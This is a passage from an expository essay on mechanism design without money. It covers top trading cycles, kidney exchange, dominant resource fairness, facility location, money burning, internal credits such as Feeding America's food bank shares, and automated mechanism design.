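Under *serial choice*, people choose in a fixed order and each takes their favourite of the remaining plots. Nobody can influence which plots remain at their turn, so each person does best by taking the one they really want. A random order gives everyone the same chance of an early turn. According to the course notes *Mechanism Design without Money* (2025), the rule stops being truthful if people can submit only part of their ranking. A student who can list only four courses and might get a late turn has a reason to leave out the most popular ones.

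Serial choice can waste a lot of value. Suppose Ann chooses first, and she values the sunny plot at $11 and the shady one at $10. Ben values the sunny plot at $100 and the shady one at nothing. Ann takes the sunny plot, so the total value is $11, when it would be $110 if Ben had the sunny plot and Ann the shady one. VCG would choose that second allocation and charge Ben the $1 that Ann loses.

Now suppose each neighbour already owns a plot and they want to swap. *Algorithmic Game Theory* (2015) describes a method that David Gale proposed, the *top trading cycles* algorithm:

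1. Each person points to the owner of the plot they like best, who may be themselves.
2. At least one closed loop must form. Everyone in a loop takes the plot they are pointing to and leaves.
3. The remaining people point to their favourites among the remaining plots, and so on until nobody remains.

Say Ann likes Ben's plot best, Ben likes Cat's, and Cat and Dan both like Ann's. Ann, Ben and Cat form a loop and swap, and Dan keeps his own plot. He can't join the loop, because the other three point to each other whatever he reports.

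Nobody gains by leaving early either. If a false report would get someone a plot early, the plot's owner must already be pointing to that person, directly or through a chain of others. Everyone in the chain keeps pointing the same way until that person leaves, so an honest participant can still get that plot later and passes it up only for a better one.

Nobody ends up with a plot they like less than their own, and no group could do better by swapping only among themselves. If nobody is indifferent between two plots, no other rule is truthful, voluntary and Pareto efficient. New Orleans used a version of the algorithm in 2012 to assign children to public schools. Because parents could rank only eight schools, a few still had a reason to misreport their preferences.

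Like serial choice, the algorithm ignores how much people care. If Dan would pay $500 for Ann's plot and Cat would give it up for $50, Cat still gets it. With payments, Dan could buy it from her. But a voluntary mechanism that always made such trades might need a subsidy, as one did for the buyer and the seller.

### Kidney exchange

Some people who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to give one but has the wrong blood type. Suppose one patient has type A and a donor with type B, while another has type B and a donor with type A. The patients can solve the problem by swapping donors.

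They can't solve it by buying a kidney, which is illegal in nearly every country. In the United States, the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 bans payment for organs, and a 2007 amendment clarifies that the ban doesn't cover swaps between pairs. Roughgarden (2016), in *Kidney Exchange and Stable Matching*, reports that exchanges enable thousands of transplants every year and that ideas from mechanism design have deeply influenced them.

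Top trading cycles could in principle handle this, with patients in place of owners and donors in place of plots. But nobody can legally force a donor to donate after their relative has received a kidney, so hospitals usually perform all the operations in a loop at once. A loop of three pairs takes six operations. Exchanges therefore rely on short loops, and on chains that start with a donor who has no particular patient in mind.

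Hospitals have their own incentives, and can keep patients off the register and arrange swaps privately. Procaccia and Tennenholtz list this problem among those that researchers have tackled without payments. Suppose seven patients form a row, and each can swap donors only with a neighbour. Hospital A treats patients 1, 5 and 6, and hospital B treats the others. An exchange can arrange at most three swaps, which leave out one patient: 1, 3, 5 or 7.

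- If one of A's patients misses out, A would have done better to swap 5 and 6 privately. The exchange would then have matched 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and all of A's patients would have got a kidney.
- If one of B's patients misses out, B would have done better to swap 2 and 3 privately. The exchange would then have matched 4 with 5 and 6 with 7.

No rule that always arranges the most transplants can therefore give both hospitals a reason to register everyone.

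Without prices, the organizers of a kidney exchange can't reliably learn from patients what a kidney is worth to them. This matters less than it does for garden plots, because doctors can assess how urgently a patient needs a transplant, and the amount a patient could pay would be a poor measure of need.

### Shared computers

*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposes a rule for people who share computers and need several resources in fixed proportions. *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) explains it with two users, here called Ann and Ben, who share 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of Ann's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of Ben's needs 3 processors and 1 GB.

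A user's *dominant resource* is the resource their tasks need the largest fraction of. One of Ann's tasks takes 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so her dominant resource is memory. Ben's is processors. The rule gives both users the same share $x$ of their dominant resource and makes $x$ as large as possible. Ann then uses $x/2$ of the processors and $x$ of the memory, and Ben uses $x$ of the processors and $x/6$ of the memory. The processors run out first, at $x = 2/3$. Ann gets 3 processors and 12 GB, enough for 3 tasks, and Ben gets 6 processors and 2 GB, enough for 2.

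If Ann claims a task needs 2 processors, $x$ falls to 1/2 and she can run only 2.25 tasks. If she claims it needs half a processor, $x$ rises to 0.8, but she gets only 1.8 processors and can run 1.8 tasks. Parkes and colleagues show that no lie can help. If a lie lowers $x$ or leaves it unchanged, the liar gets no more of their dominant resource. If a lie raises $x$, everyone else gets more of everything, including the resource that had run out, so the liar gets less of that resource.

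Giving the users equal internal credits and letting them buy resources at market prices would not be truthful. Ann could run 4.09 tasks and Ben 1.64, but Ben could raise his number to 1.8 by claiming that he needs 2 GB per task. Dominant resource fairness is truthful. It also lets every user run at least as many tasks as an equal split of the resources would, and nobody prefers another user's allotment to their own.

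These guarantees can greatly reduce total output. Suppose 100 users share processors and memory. One needs only processors, another needs only memory, and the other 98 need equal fractions of both. The rule gives everyone 1/99 of their dominant resource, and these shares add up to about 1.01. Giving all the processors to the first user and all the memory to the second would raise the total to 2. Parkes and colleagues prove that, with $m$ resources, no truthful rule without payments can guarantee more than about $1/m$ of the best total.

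The best total is a harsh standard, since it leaves 98 users with nothing. In *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing*, Lou and Luo (2026) instead compare rules with the best allotment in which everyone gets at least the value of an equal split and nobody envies another user. With two resources and $n$ users, they found a truthful rule for which the best fair total is at most $1 + 1/n$ times the rule's own, so with 100 users the loss is at most about 1%. With three or more resources, no truthful rule that guarantees the value of an equal split can improve on the factor of $m$, even if it uses chance. Fithian, Niazadeh and Nuti independently proved the three-resource case with essentially the same argument, and both teams used AI assistance.

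All these results assume that users can run fractions of a task. Parkes and colleagues prove that if tasks are indivisible, no truthful rule can be Pareto efficient and also guarantee everyone the value of an equal split. In either case, a job that has to finish tonight counts the same in a total of shares as one that can wait until next week. Users could show this difference if they could pay.

### Routes between networks

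The internet consists of many separately owned networks, and each decides for itself where to send traffic. Under the Border Gateway Protocol, a network announces to its neighbours the route it uses to each destination, and each neighbour picks the one it prefers among the routes on offer. An owner might gain by having its network announce a route that doesn't exist, for example to attract traffic. Procaccia and Tennenholtz count work by Levin and colleagues on this problem as mechanism design without money. Hagay Levin, Michael Schapira and Aviv Zohar proved in 2008 that honestly following the protocol is best for each network under two conditions:

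- networks can check that the routes their neighbours announce are really available;
- their preferences contain no *dispute wheel*, a circular conflict over routes.

Three networks routing to the same destination can form a dispute wheel. Suppose the first prefers to go through the second, the second through the third, and the third through the first, but only when that neighbour has a direct route. If the first goes direct, the third goes through it. The second then has to go direct, so the first switches to going through the second, and the third loses its preferred route. The routes keep changing in this way and never settle. The usual commercial arrangements, in which networks prefer routes through paying customers, rule out such wheels.

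The guarantee assumes that the other networks follow the protocol too, so it is weaker than dominant-strategy truthfulness. The routes also needn't have the highest total value. If a route saves one network a cent and costs another a thousand dollars, the protocol gives the first network no reason to avoid it, though the two may agree on another route in a private contract.

### Decisions by chance

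Gibbard's 1977 theorem describes every truthful voting rule that uses chance and asks only for rankings. Each such rule is equivalent to drawing a simpler rule at random, where the simpler rules either depend on a single voter's ballot or can elect only two of the options. If there are at least three options and the rule must choose any option that all voters rank first, the only truthful rule is *random dictatorship*, which picks one voter with fixed probabilities and elects that voter's first choice.

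Random dictatorship gives each of the residents' options a one-in-three chance, so on average it does as well as Green and Laffont's method of leaving out one person, without payments. A majority vote between two options drawn at random gives the same odds, because the residents' majority preferences form a cycle.

Random dictatorship can do far worse, because it never picks a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Suppose 100 voters each have a different favourite, worth $100 to them and nothing to anyone else, and all of them value a compromise at $90. The rule always produces a total value of $100, while the compromise would produce $9,000.

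Chance lets voters reveal something about the strength of their preferences. The more they like a compromise, the larger the chance of getting their favourite they would give up for it. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* cites several papers in which rules with more than two options use this kind of information to raise welfare without payments. These rules are meant to be truthful only in the Bayesian sense and, like voting credits, compare a voter's options only with each other.

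### Results that are close to the best

Procaccia and Tennenholtz proposed keeping the rule truthful without payments and measuring how far its result can fall short of the best one. Suppose the people on the road want to keep the longest walk to the bus stop as short as possible. The best place is 450 metres, halfway between Ann and Eve, where the longest walk is 350 metres. But if the rule picked the midpoint of the reported addresses, Eve could claim to live at 1,500 metres and get the stop at her door.

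A truthful alternative is to put the stop at the westernmost house. Eve then walks 700 metres, twice the best possible maximum. No deterministic truthful rule can guarantee a better ratio. Suppose two people live at 0 and 100, and the rule puts the stop at 60. If the second person lived at 60 instead, the best stop would be at 30, and a rule that kept the longest walk below twice the best possible would have to put the stop somewhere between 0 and 60. The second person could then gain by reporting 100, which would move the stop to 60. The same argument works for any point from the middle eastwards, and its mirror image works for points to the west.

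Choosing the stop at random improves the ratio to 3/2. The rule picks the westernmost and easternmost houses with probability 1/4 each, and the midpoint with probability 1/2. The longest walk then averages 525 metres. If Eve claims to live 100 metres further east, the easternmost stop moves 100 metres away from her and the midpoint moves 50 metres closer, so her average walk stays the same.

Procaccia and Tennenholtz also prove that no truthful rule can beat 3/2. Suppose two people live at 0 and 100. Their walks add up to at least 100, so one of them, say the second, walks at least 50 on average. Now suppose the second person lives at 200 instead. The stop must be at least 50 metres from 100 on average, or someone who lived at 100 would report 200. The longest walk is 100 plus that distance, so it averages at least 150, while a stop at 100 would make it 100.

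With payments, the group could have the best stop every time. Each person would pay for the distance their report moves the stop, at the rate they would pay to avoid walking. Without Eve, the midpoint would be at 350, so she would pay for 100 metres and walk 350. Her total of 450 metres is the distance from her house to 350, and no lie can make it smaller. Roberts' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes people may attach any number to any outcome, and here everyone's loss is the distance they walk. If Eve's pain were private information, she could no longer rely on these payments to bring the stop closer.

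Two bus stops are harder to place than one. Putting them at the westernmost and easternmost houses is truthful, and the longest walk is again at most twice as long as it needs to be. Procaccia and Tennenholtz reduce this ratio to 5/3 with a randomised rule. But the total distance people walk can be far greater than necessary. Suppose 98 people live at the same spot, one lives 100 metres to the west and one lives 100 metres to the east. The rule that puts the stops at the two ends makes the 98 walk 9,800 metres in total. With one stop at their spot and the other at either end, only one person would have to walk, and only 100 metres. Lu and colleagues showed in 2010 that under every deterministic truthful rule, the worst-case ratio of the total distance to the smallest possible total grows in proportion to the number of people, while a randomised rule can keep the ratio to at most four.

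The road can also be part of a network with junctions and loops. Alon and colleagues designed a randomised truthful rule for a single stop that keeps the total distance within twice the minimum on any such network. Random dictatorship, which puts the stop at the house of a randomly chosen person, is enough to achieve this. The survey *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021) cites work on many further variants, such as facilities that people want far away and rules that resist false identities. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games Under a Prelocated Facility* (2026) covers cases where one facility is already in place.

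*Mechanism Design for Facility Location using Predictions* (2025) belongs to a line of research in which the designer has a forecast, for example from past data. A truthful rule can use the forecast through Moulin's fixed ballots. If the designer correctly forecasts that the best place for the stop is 450, they can add four fixed ballots there to the five reports, and the median is then 450. If the forecast is badly wrong, say 2,000, the stop goes to Eve's house at 800, and the longest walk is 700 metres, no worse than the deterministic guarantee without a forecast.

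## Delay, wasted effort and internal credits in place of money

A group that can't use money can still learn something about how strongly people care by making them give up something else, such as time or tokens they could have spent on another item.

### Charges that nobody receives

Many computer systems have no way to collect money but can easily make their service worse. A router can delay or drop traffic, a scheduler can hold back a job, and a mail server can demand a slow calculation before it accepts a message. A user who puts up with this is worse off, just as they would be after paying, but nobody else is any richer. Hartline and Roughgarden (2008), in *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning*, judge such mechanisms by their *residual surplus*, the total value that users get minus everything they burn:

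$$\sum_i (v_i x_i - p_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if user $i$ gets the service and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the amount they burn. From the residents' point of view, pivot payments that left the street were also burnt, so their residual surplus was 25.

Suppose two users want the same network connection and value it at $v_1$ and $v_2$, with $v_1$ the larger. Under a second-price rule, the first user gets the connection but wastes delay or effort worth $v_2$, which leaves a net benefit of $v_1 - v_2$. A lottery with equal odds wastes nothing and leaves an average benefit of $(v_1 + v_2)/2$, so it does better exactly when $v_1 < 3v_2$. With values of 10 and 6, the lottery leaves 8 and the second-price rule leaves 4. With values of 10 and 2, the lottery leaves 6 and the second-price rule leaves 8.

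The operator doesn't know the values, so it can't simply pick the better rule. It can hold the lottery with probability 2/3 and use the second-price rule otherwise. The average residual surplus is then

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{v_1+v_2}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}(v_1 - v_2) = \tfrac{2}{3}v_1,$$

so the two users always keep two thirds of the highest value on average. Both rules are truthful, and so is the mixture.

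An operator that knows the distribution of users' values can do better. If values have distribution $F$ and density $f$, the expected residual surplus of a truthful mechanism is the expected total of $(1 - F(v))/f(v)$ over the users it serves. When this ratio falls as $v$ rises, the operator would like to favour users with low values, but no truthful mechanism can do that, so its best option is a lottery that ignores the reports. For example, if two users compete for one slot and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, together they keep 1/2 on average with a lottery and 1/3 with a second-price rule. When the ratio rises with $v$, as it does if a few users have values far above everyone else's, the second-price rule is best. When the ratio rises over some values and falls over others, the best mechanism accepts only certain bids and breaks ties at random.

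Hartline and Roughgarden also compare burning with real payments when there are $k$ identical units and $n$ users who want one each. VCG with real payments always achieves the full total value. Without any charges, a lottery guarantees only $k/n$ of it, and no other rule does significantly better. With burning, the operator can choose a group size at random from $k, 2k, 4k$ and so on up to $n$, then hold a lottery among that many of the highest bidders at the next-highest bid. This guarantees at least

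$$\frac{1}{2\left(1 + \log_2 (n/k)\right)}$$

of the full value. For one unit and 1,024 users, that is 1/22, compared with 1/1,024 for the plain lottery.

No burning mechanism can avoid a logarithmic loss. Suppose the 1,024 values are drawn at random from an exponential distribution with an average of 1. No burning mechanism then does better than a lottery, which produces an average value of 1, while the highest value averages about 7.5. Hartline and Roughgarden call the loss from burning "relatively modest". It is modest compared with a lottery's worst-case loss, but users in this example keep only 13% of the possible value and would gain a lot from a working payment system.

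Burning doesn't remove the assumption of quasilinear utility, because each user's utility is still a value minus a charge. The operator also has to know how much a given delay costs each user. Suppose a server slot is worth $20 to Dan and $100 to Eve, and each hour of waiting costs Dan $1 and Eve $10. If the slot goes to whoever will wait longest, Dan gets it, because he will wait up to 20 hours and Eve only 10. An operator that knows these costs can adjust for them. If they are private, the operator knows neither how much each user values the slot nor how much waiting costs them, and Hartline and Roughgarden note that there are very few positive results for such problems.

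### Tokens with no outside value

Internal credits let people compete for goods without wasting anything. But like voting credits, they are worthless outside the mechanism, so they aren't quasilinear money. In the repeated auction that *Online Resource Sharing* (2025) analyses, participants care only about the total value of the rounds they win. With only one auction, everyone bids their whole budget, whether the item is worth $1 or $1,000 to them.

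Credits become more like money when there are many auctions, as they do when there are many votes. Suppose Ann's laboratory auctions the use of a microscope on each of 100 days. She has 300 credits, and the highest rival bid is always 10 credits, so she has enough for 30 days. The value of a day to her is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. Her best plan is to win the days worth more than about $7, so a credit is worth about 70 cents to her. In a second-price auction, she should bid her dollar value divided by 0.70. Winning one day hardly changes this figure, because she still has enough credits for 29 of the remaining 99. She therefore behaves almost as if she had quasilinear utility, with each credit worth a fixed 70 cents.

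This stops working near the end. On the last day, Ann would spend 10 leftover credits on a day worth 10 cents to her. If she has had more good days than expected, she may have no credits left on a day worth $10 to her. With more rounds, these mistakes affect a smaller share of the total.

Designers can convert mechanisms that need money into ones that use internal credits. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) outlines one method, in which a planner estimates how much each user would spend in a repeated auction with real money and gives them a similar amount of credits at the start. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (Cai, Li and Wu, 2026) reports a result by Gorokh and colleagues that the loss in performance and the gains from misreporting both approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

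The planner's estimate depends on knowing how people's values are distributed. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) drops this requirement by auditing participants' claims afterwards, which takes resources. Its mechanism still needs one number for each person, their average gain per round if everyone were honest, but this is easier to estimate than the distribution.

Similar conversions work for shared goods. In *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025), the group runs a payment mechanism in every round and charges the payments in credits. Once a person's balance falls below the largest amount they could owe, the mechanism counts all their later reports as zero. This prevents debt, but anyone who spends their credits too fast has no say in the remaining rounds.

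*Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (Braverman, 2021) describes a mechanism that charges VCG prices in credits. Everyone starts with the same number of credits, and the mechanism improves the outcome in small steps. At each step, it maximises a weighted total of people's values, and each person can raise their own weight if they are willing to spend more credits. At the end, each person either is as happy as they can be or has spent all their credits, so everyone who has run out has imposed the same total loss on the others. If the process converges, reporting one's preferences honestly is approximately a dominant strategy. Braverman can't guarantee that it will converge, but the participants can check afterwards whether it did.

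Credits can also circulate as a medium of exchange. *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (2026) proposes this for air traffic slots, which participants already hold and may want to trade. A credit is valuable there because it can buy a slot later. In any such system, participants who never expect to need their credits are a problem because they have no reason to bid carefully, even over a long horizon.

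### Linking many decisions

A group can get a similar effect without credits by limiting how often people may claim to care a lot. Suppose Ann and Ben share a van for 100 days. Each day, the van is worth $10 or $2 to each of them, with equal probability. If they were deciding only one day, both would claim $10, so they could do no better than toss a coin, for an average value of $6. Giving the van to whoever values it more would raise the average to $8.

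The mechanism in Jackson and Sonnenschein's *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007) would require each of them to report $10 on exactly 50 of the 100 days. If Ben's claims look random to Ann, she gets the van with probability 3/4 on days when she claims $10 and 1/4 on the others. She can expect the van on 50 days whatever she does, and her claims only affect which days she is likely to get it. She therefore does best to match her claims to her real needs as closely as the quota allows. If she has 54 days of great need, she has to understate four of them. On average, each person must misreport on about 4 days if there are 100 days, and on about 40 if there are 10,000.

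Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that this works for collective decisions in general. When a group links many independent copies of the same decision, the loss caused by private information becomes negligible. The method doesn't require payments or comparisons between people's utilities. Every equilibrium approaches the intended result, and coalitions can't manipulate it. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a bound that was too tight, but the share of lies still vanishes.

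The designer must know how often each person has a great need. If Ann needed the van badly on 70 days, the quota would force her to understate her need on 20 of them. If she learns her needs one day at a time, she also has to guess whether to save a claim for later. Cai and colleagues describe an alternative by Balseiro and colleagues, in which the designer rewards honest reports with promises of future allocations. Its results approach the best possible total as participants become more patient.

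### Food banks

Feeding America, a non-profit, passes donated food from manufacturers and shops to more than 200 regional food banks. Until 2005 it allocated the food by queue. The food bank at the front had four to six hours to accept a truckload, and Feeding America counted a refusal as if the food bank had taken the food. Feeding America knew little about what the food banks already had, and once offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which had a warehouse full of them. Charging money would have revealed more about their needs, but food banks that were good at raising funds could have outbid those in poorer areas.

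Prendergast (2017), in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, describes a credit system that he designed for Feeding America with a committee of food bank directors, staff and academics. Each food bank receives credits called shares, roughly in proportion to the number of poor people in its area. Twice a day, food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads of food, and the highest bidder wins. At midnight, Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day among all the food banks, again according to need. Smaller food banks can borrow shares. For an unwanted load, a food bank can bid as low as −2,000 shares, meaning it receives shares for taking the food.

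These auctions aren't truthful, because winners pay their own bids. Prendergast argued for a second-price rule, but others on the committee thought "you pay what you bid" was clearer. The bids were still informative. The queue had treated every pound of food alike, but in the auctions a food bank could buy 49 pounds of fresh produce for the price of one pound of cereal.

Prendergast (2022) estimates in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* that moving food to where food banks wanted it raised its value by 21%, or $115 million a year. Shorter journeys saved another $16 million. Small food banks acquired 72% more pounds per client than large ones. Donations rose by over 100 million pounds, although Hurricane Katrina struck soon after the change and may explain part of that.

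In *Choice by Design*, Altmann fitted a model of bidding to 26,617 auctions from 2014 to 2017. He estimates that the credit system is worth the same as a 32.7% increase in the quantity of food, and that 87.9% of food banks are better off than they would be under the queue. He estimated a gain of 17.1% in an earlier draft, so the figure depends a lot on the model. He attributes 48% of the gain to offering many loads at once and only 36% to letting food banks show how much they want each load. Feeding America might therefore have achieved much of the gain just by letting food banks choose from a longer list.

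Prendergast gives two reasons why shares keep their value. More than a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that saves its shares won't have to wait long for something it wants. Food banks also have no known last day after which leftover shares would be worthless.

Food banks with plenty of food from other donors built up large stocks of shares. This hoarding lowered prices, which helped the other food banks. Those that mostly bought low-priced food got 66% more of it than under the queue, and 10% more high-priced food. Feeding America stops giving shares to any food bank that has 200,000. It also adjusts the number of shares each year to the amount of food, so that past prices remain a useful guide to bidding.

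Prendergast (2016), in a draft of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, reports that Feeding America had decided to take fresh produce out of the auctions because it spoils too quickly. The produce would instead go to whichever food bank could collect it fastest.

Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) follows a Missouri food bank trying to get baby formula after a government shutdown disrupted the usual supply. The Missouri food bank won a load of snacks for 3,000 shares, but a New York food bank won the formula for 40,000, more than Missouri had in its account. New York's bid shows that it wanted formula more than the other food it could have bought with those shares, but not that families in New York needed formula more than families in Missouri did.

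### University courses

Some business schools give students a fixed number of points to bid for places on popular courses. Students soon graduate, so points have less time to gain a steady value than food banks' shares do. The points work mainly by making students choose between courses on offer at the same time.

A school can make mistakes if it treats bids for courses as preferences. Suppose Eve has 100 points to bid. A bid of 10 usually wins a seat in her favourite course, but her second choice, which meets at the same hour, usually takes 80. She sensibly bids 15 for the first and 85 for the second. If both bids are high enough, a school that assumes she prefers the course with the higher bid will enrol her in her second choice.

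Eric Budish and several colleagues developed Course Match to avoid this, and the Wharton School adopted it. Students report how much they value courses instead of bidding. A computer gives them nearly equal budgets of credits and looks for prices at which every student can have the best timetable within their budget. Prices that fill every course exactly may not exist, because seats are indivisible and students want particular combinations. Budish proved in 2011 that the mismatch can always be kept small. At a school with 50 courses where each student takes five, some prices put every course within about 11 seats of its capacity, however many students there are. In a large school, one student's report hardly moves the prices, so a student gains little by lying.

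### Choosing between burning and credits

Like voting credits, credits for goods don't show whether a person wants everything more than usual. Suppose 100 people want a single appointment, and each has a 1% chance of valuing it at $1,000 and otherwise values it at $1. With equal credits, everyone bids all of them, so the appointment goes to a random person, who values it at $11 on average. If the organiser instead requires the winner to do paperwork that anyone would pay slightly more than $1 to avoid, only people with the high value will apply. There is a 63% chance of at least one, so the average residual surplus is about $633.

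Burning payments can also be worse than using credits. Suppose Ann values a morning slot at 10 and an afternoon slot at 6, and Ben values them at 6 and 10. Separate second-price auctions with burnt payments leave each winner with a net value of 4, for a total of 8. Suppose instead that each person divides 100 credits between the slots and wins each slot with a probability proportional to the credits they put on it. Both will then put 62.5 credits on their favourite, and the total value will be 17 on average, out of a possible 20.

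Cai and colleagues study the allocation of many different items at once, when having some items never makes another worth more to a person. They prove that the better of the two methods always achieves at least 1/3.80, or about 26%, of the highest surplus that any mechanism without real transfers could achieve. If a person's values for the items add up, the guarantee is close to a third. The values must be independent across people and items, and the designer must know their probability distributions to decide how many credits each person gets.

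## Mechanisms computed for a particular setting

VCG works for any values people might have, and the median rule works for any single-peaked preferences. Conitzer and Sandholm thought quasilinear utility was unrealistic and proposed giving up this generality. Given a designer's description of one particular decision, a computer would find the best truthful rule that uses no payments. This approach became known as *automated mechanism design*.

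### Describing the setting

The designer's description contains

- the possible outcomes;
- the types each participant might have, and the probability of each;
- the utility of every type from every outcome;
- a goal, such as the highest total utility.

The computer returns a rule that assigns an outcome, or a lottery over outcomes, to each combination of reported types.

The utilities in the description can be any numbers, so they don't have to be quasilinear. Conitzer and Sandholm left payments for later work, but a designer could include them by listing "the park, with Ann paying $10" as a separate outcome and entering her utility for it. Without quasilinear utility, the participants' numbers have no common unit. Doubling all of Ann's utilities wouldn't change her reasons to lie or be honest, but it might change which rule has the highest total, so the designer has to decide how her numbers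 compare with Ben's.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule out a truthful mechanism if the designer's list of possible preferences omits those that would give somebody a reason to lie. The median rule avoids the theorem in a similar way, but finding it depended on a recognisable pattern in people's preferences. A computer can search for a mechanism even when the list has no obvious pattern.

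### An example where chance helps

Conitzer and Sandholm give an example with two people, here called Ann and Ben. Ann is equally likely to be mild or keen about the park, and only she knows which. Ben has only one possible type.

| | Park | Library | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, if mild | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Ann, if keen | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If the designer could see Ann's type, they would choose the car park when she is mild and the park when she is keen, for an average total of 6. Under that rule, though, a mild Ann would claim to be keen, because the park is worth 1 to her and the car park is worth nothing. The best deterministic truthful rule chooses the library when she is mild, for an average total of 5.

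A randomized rule can do better by tossing a coin between the library and the car park if Ann reports that she is mild. An honest report then gives a mild Ann 1 on average, the same as a lie. The total is 3 on average when she is mild and 8 when she is keen, so the overall average is 5.5.

No truthful rule can beat this. Lowering a keen Ann's chance of the park by one percentage point reduces the total by at least 0.04. It makes lying less tempting for a mild Ann, but that raises the total by at most 0.01 when she is mild. Random dictatorship, which is truthful for all preferences, would average only 4.5 here. If both people had quasilinear utility and could use money, Ann could pay Ben 4 whenever she chose the park, and they would reach the full 6.

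### The linear program

Write $p(o \mid \theta_1, \theta_2)$ for the probability that the rule chooses outcome $o$ when two participants report types $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. These probabilities are the unknowns. Write $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ for the odds of each participant's types and $g$ for the designer's goal, such as the sum of the two utilities. The computer maximises

$$\sum_{\theta_1, \theta_2} \pi_1(\theta_1)\, \pi_2(\theta_2) \sum_o p(o \mid \theta_1, \theta_2)\, g(\theta_1, \theta_2, o).$$

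For dominant-strategy truthfulness, the first participant must satisfy

$$\sum_o p(o \mid \theta_1, \theta_2)\, u_1(\theta_1, o) \ge \sum_o p(o \mid \hat\theta_1, \theta_2)\, u_1(\theta_1, o)$$

for every true type $\theta_1$, every false report $\hat\theta_1$ and every report $\theta_2$ by the other. The second participant must satisfy the same condition with the roles reversed. The probabilities can't be negative, and they must add up to 1 for each pair of reports. For Bayesian truthfulness, the designer averages both sides of the inequality over the other participant's types.

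With two participants, two types each and three outcomes, there are four pairs of reports and so 12 unknown probabilities. Truthfulness requires eight constraints, one for each combination of a participant, their true type and the other's report, since each type has only one possible lie. The Bayesian version requires only four. Both versions also have four constraints that make the probabilities for each pair of reports sum to 1, and 12 that keep probabilities from being negative.

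In the example with Ann and Ben, Ben's single type leaves six unknowns. If $p$ stands for the probabilities when Ann reports that she is mild and $q$ for those when she reports that she is keen, the two truthfulness constraints are

$$p_{\text{park}} + 2p_{\text{library}} \ge q_{\text{park}} + 2q_{\text{library}},$$
$$8q_{\text{park}} + 2q_{\text{library}} \ge 8p_{\text{park}} + 2p_{\text{library}}.$$

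Every unknown is multiplied only by a known number, so this is a *linear program*, which computers can solve in time that grows moderately with the problem's size.

### Why deterministic rules are harder to find

A deterministic rule must set every probability to 0 or 1. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best such rule is NP-complete for both kinds of truthfulness, even with two participants and total utility as the goal. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-complete problem.

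The proof for dominant strategies starts from the *independent set* problem, which is to find a given number of points in a network with no line between any two of them. It turns the network into a design problem in which each participant's type is one of the points, all equally likely.

- If both participants have the same point, the rule can choose a "high" outcome worth 2 to each of them or a "low" outcome worth 1 to each.
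- If they have different points with no line between them, an outcome worth 2 to each is available.
- If a line connects their points, the rule can give either participant a huge prize, but the other then gets only 1. The prize is so large that the best rule always awards it.

Heavy penalties deter every lie except claiming the other participant's point when that point has a high outcome. That lie gives the liar 2. If two points connected by a line both had high outcomes and the participants had those points, whoever missed the prize would get 1 by being honest and 2 by claiming the other's point. A truthful rule therefore can't give high outcomes to two connected points. Each high outcome raises the total, so finding the best rule means finding the largest set of points in which no two are connected.

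The argument for Bayesian truthfulness uses the *knapsack* problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. One participant's types represent the items, and packing an item reduces the other participant's utility. If the packed items exceed the limit, the other participant does better on average by lying.

These results also imply that randomizing the mechanism must sometimes raise the total, unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly. If it never did, the linear program would give the best deterministic total and so solve an NP-complete problem quickly.

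### Errors in the description

The best rule for Ann and Ben leaves a mild Ann indifferent between honesty and lying. If she valued the park at 1.01 instead of 1, she would claim to be keen and always get the park. The average total would drop to about 4.5, while the deterministic rule would still give about 5. The designer can add a safety margin by choosing the library 55% of the time instead of 50% when Ann reports that she is mild. She then stays honest as long as the park is worth no more than 1.1 to her, and the average total falls only from 5.5 to 5.45.

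Wrong probabilities matter less under dominant-strategy truthfulness, because they affect only how well the mechanism meets its goal. If Ann is keen only 10% of the time, she still reports honestly, but the rule averages 3.5, whereas always choosing the car park would average 4. Under Bayesian truthfulness with several participants, wrong probabilities can also make lying worthwhile, as they can under dAGVA.

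### Size and explanation

The number of unknowns grows exponentially with the number of participants, and Conitzer and Sandholm say their method is practical only for small groups. Suppose ten voters each have one of six types, one for each ranking of three options. There are about 60 million combinations of reports, and the rule needs three probabilities for each. If all the voters have the same possible types with the same odds, the designer can treat them alike without lowering the best total. Only the number of voters of each type then matters, which reduces the combinations to 3,003. With 100 voters, even this reduced count is about 97 million.

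Curry, Fan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automated Mechanism Design* that a designer has to replace continuous values with a grid, and that rounding people's true values to the grid can make lying profitable. Researchers have methods that restore Bayesian truthfulness with limited loss to the designer's goal.

Participants also may not understand why they should be honest. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* warns that the solution can be a "giant inscrutable table of numbers". Software could check every truthfulness constraint for a participant, but the participant would still have to trust the software. Many laboratory subjects misreported under the pivot mechanism, which is much easier to explain than a table with millions of entries.

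### Learned auctions

Much of the later research uses neural networks trained on samples of people's types, so the designer doesn't need a full table. It mainly concerns auctions that raise as much revenue as possible, because theorists know very little about the best way to sell several items to several bidders. These auctions again involve payments and quasilinear utility.

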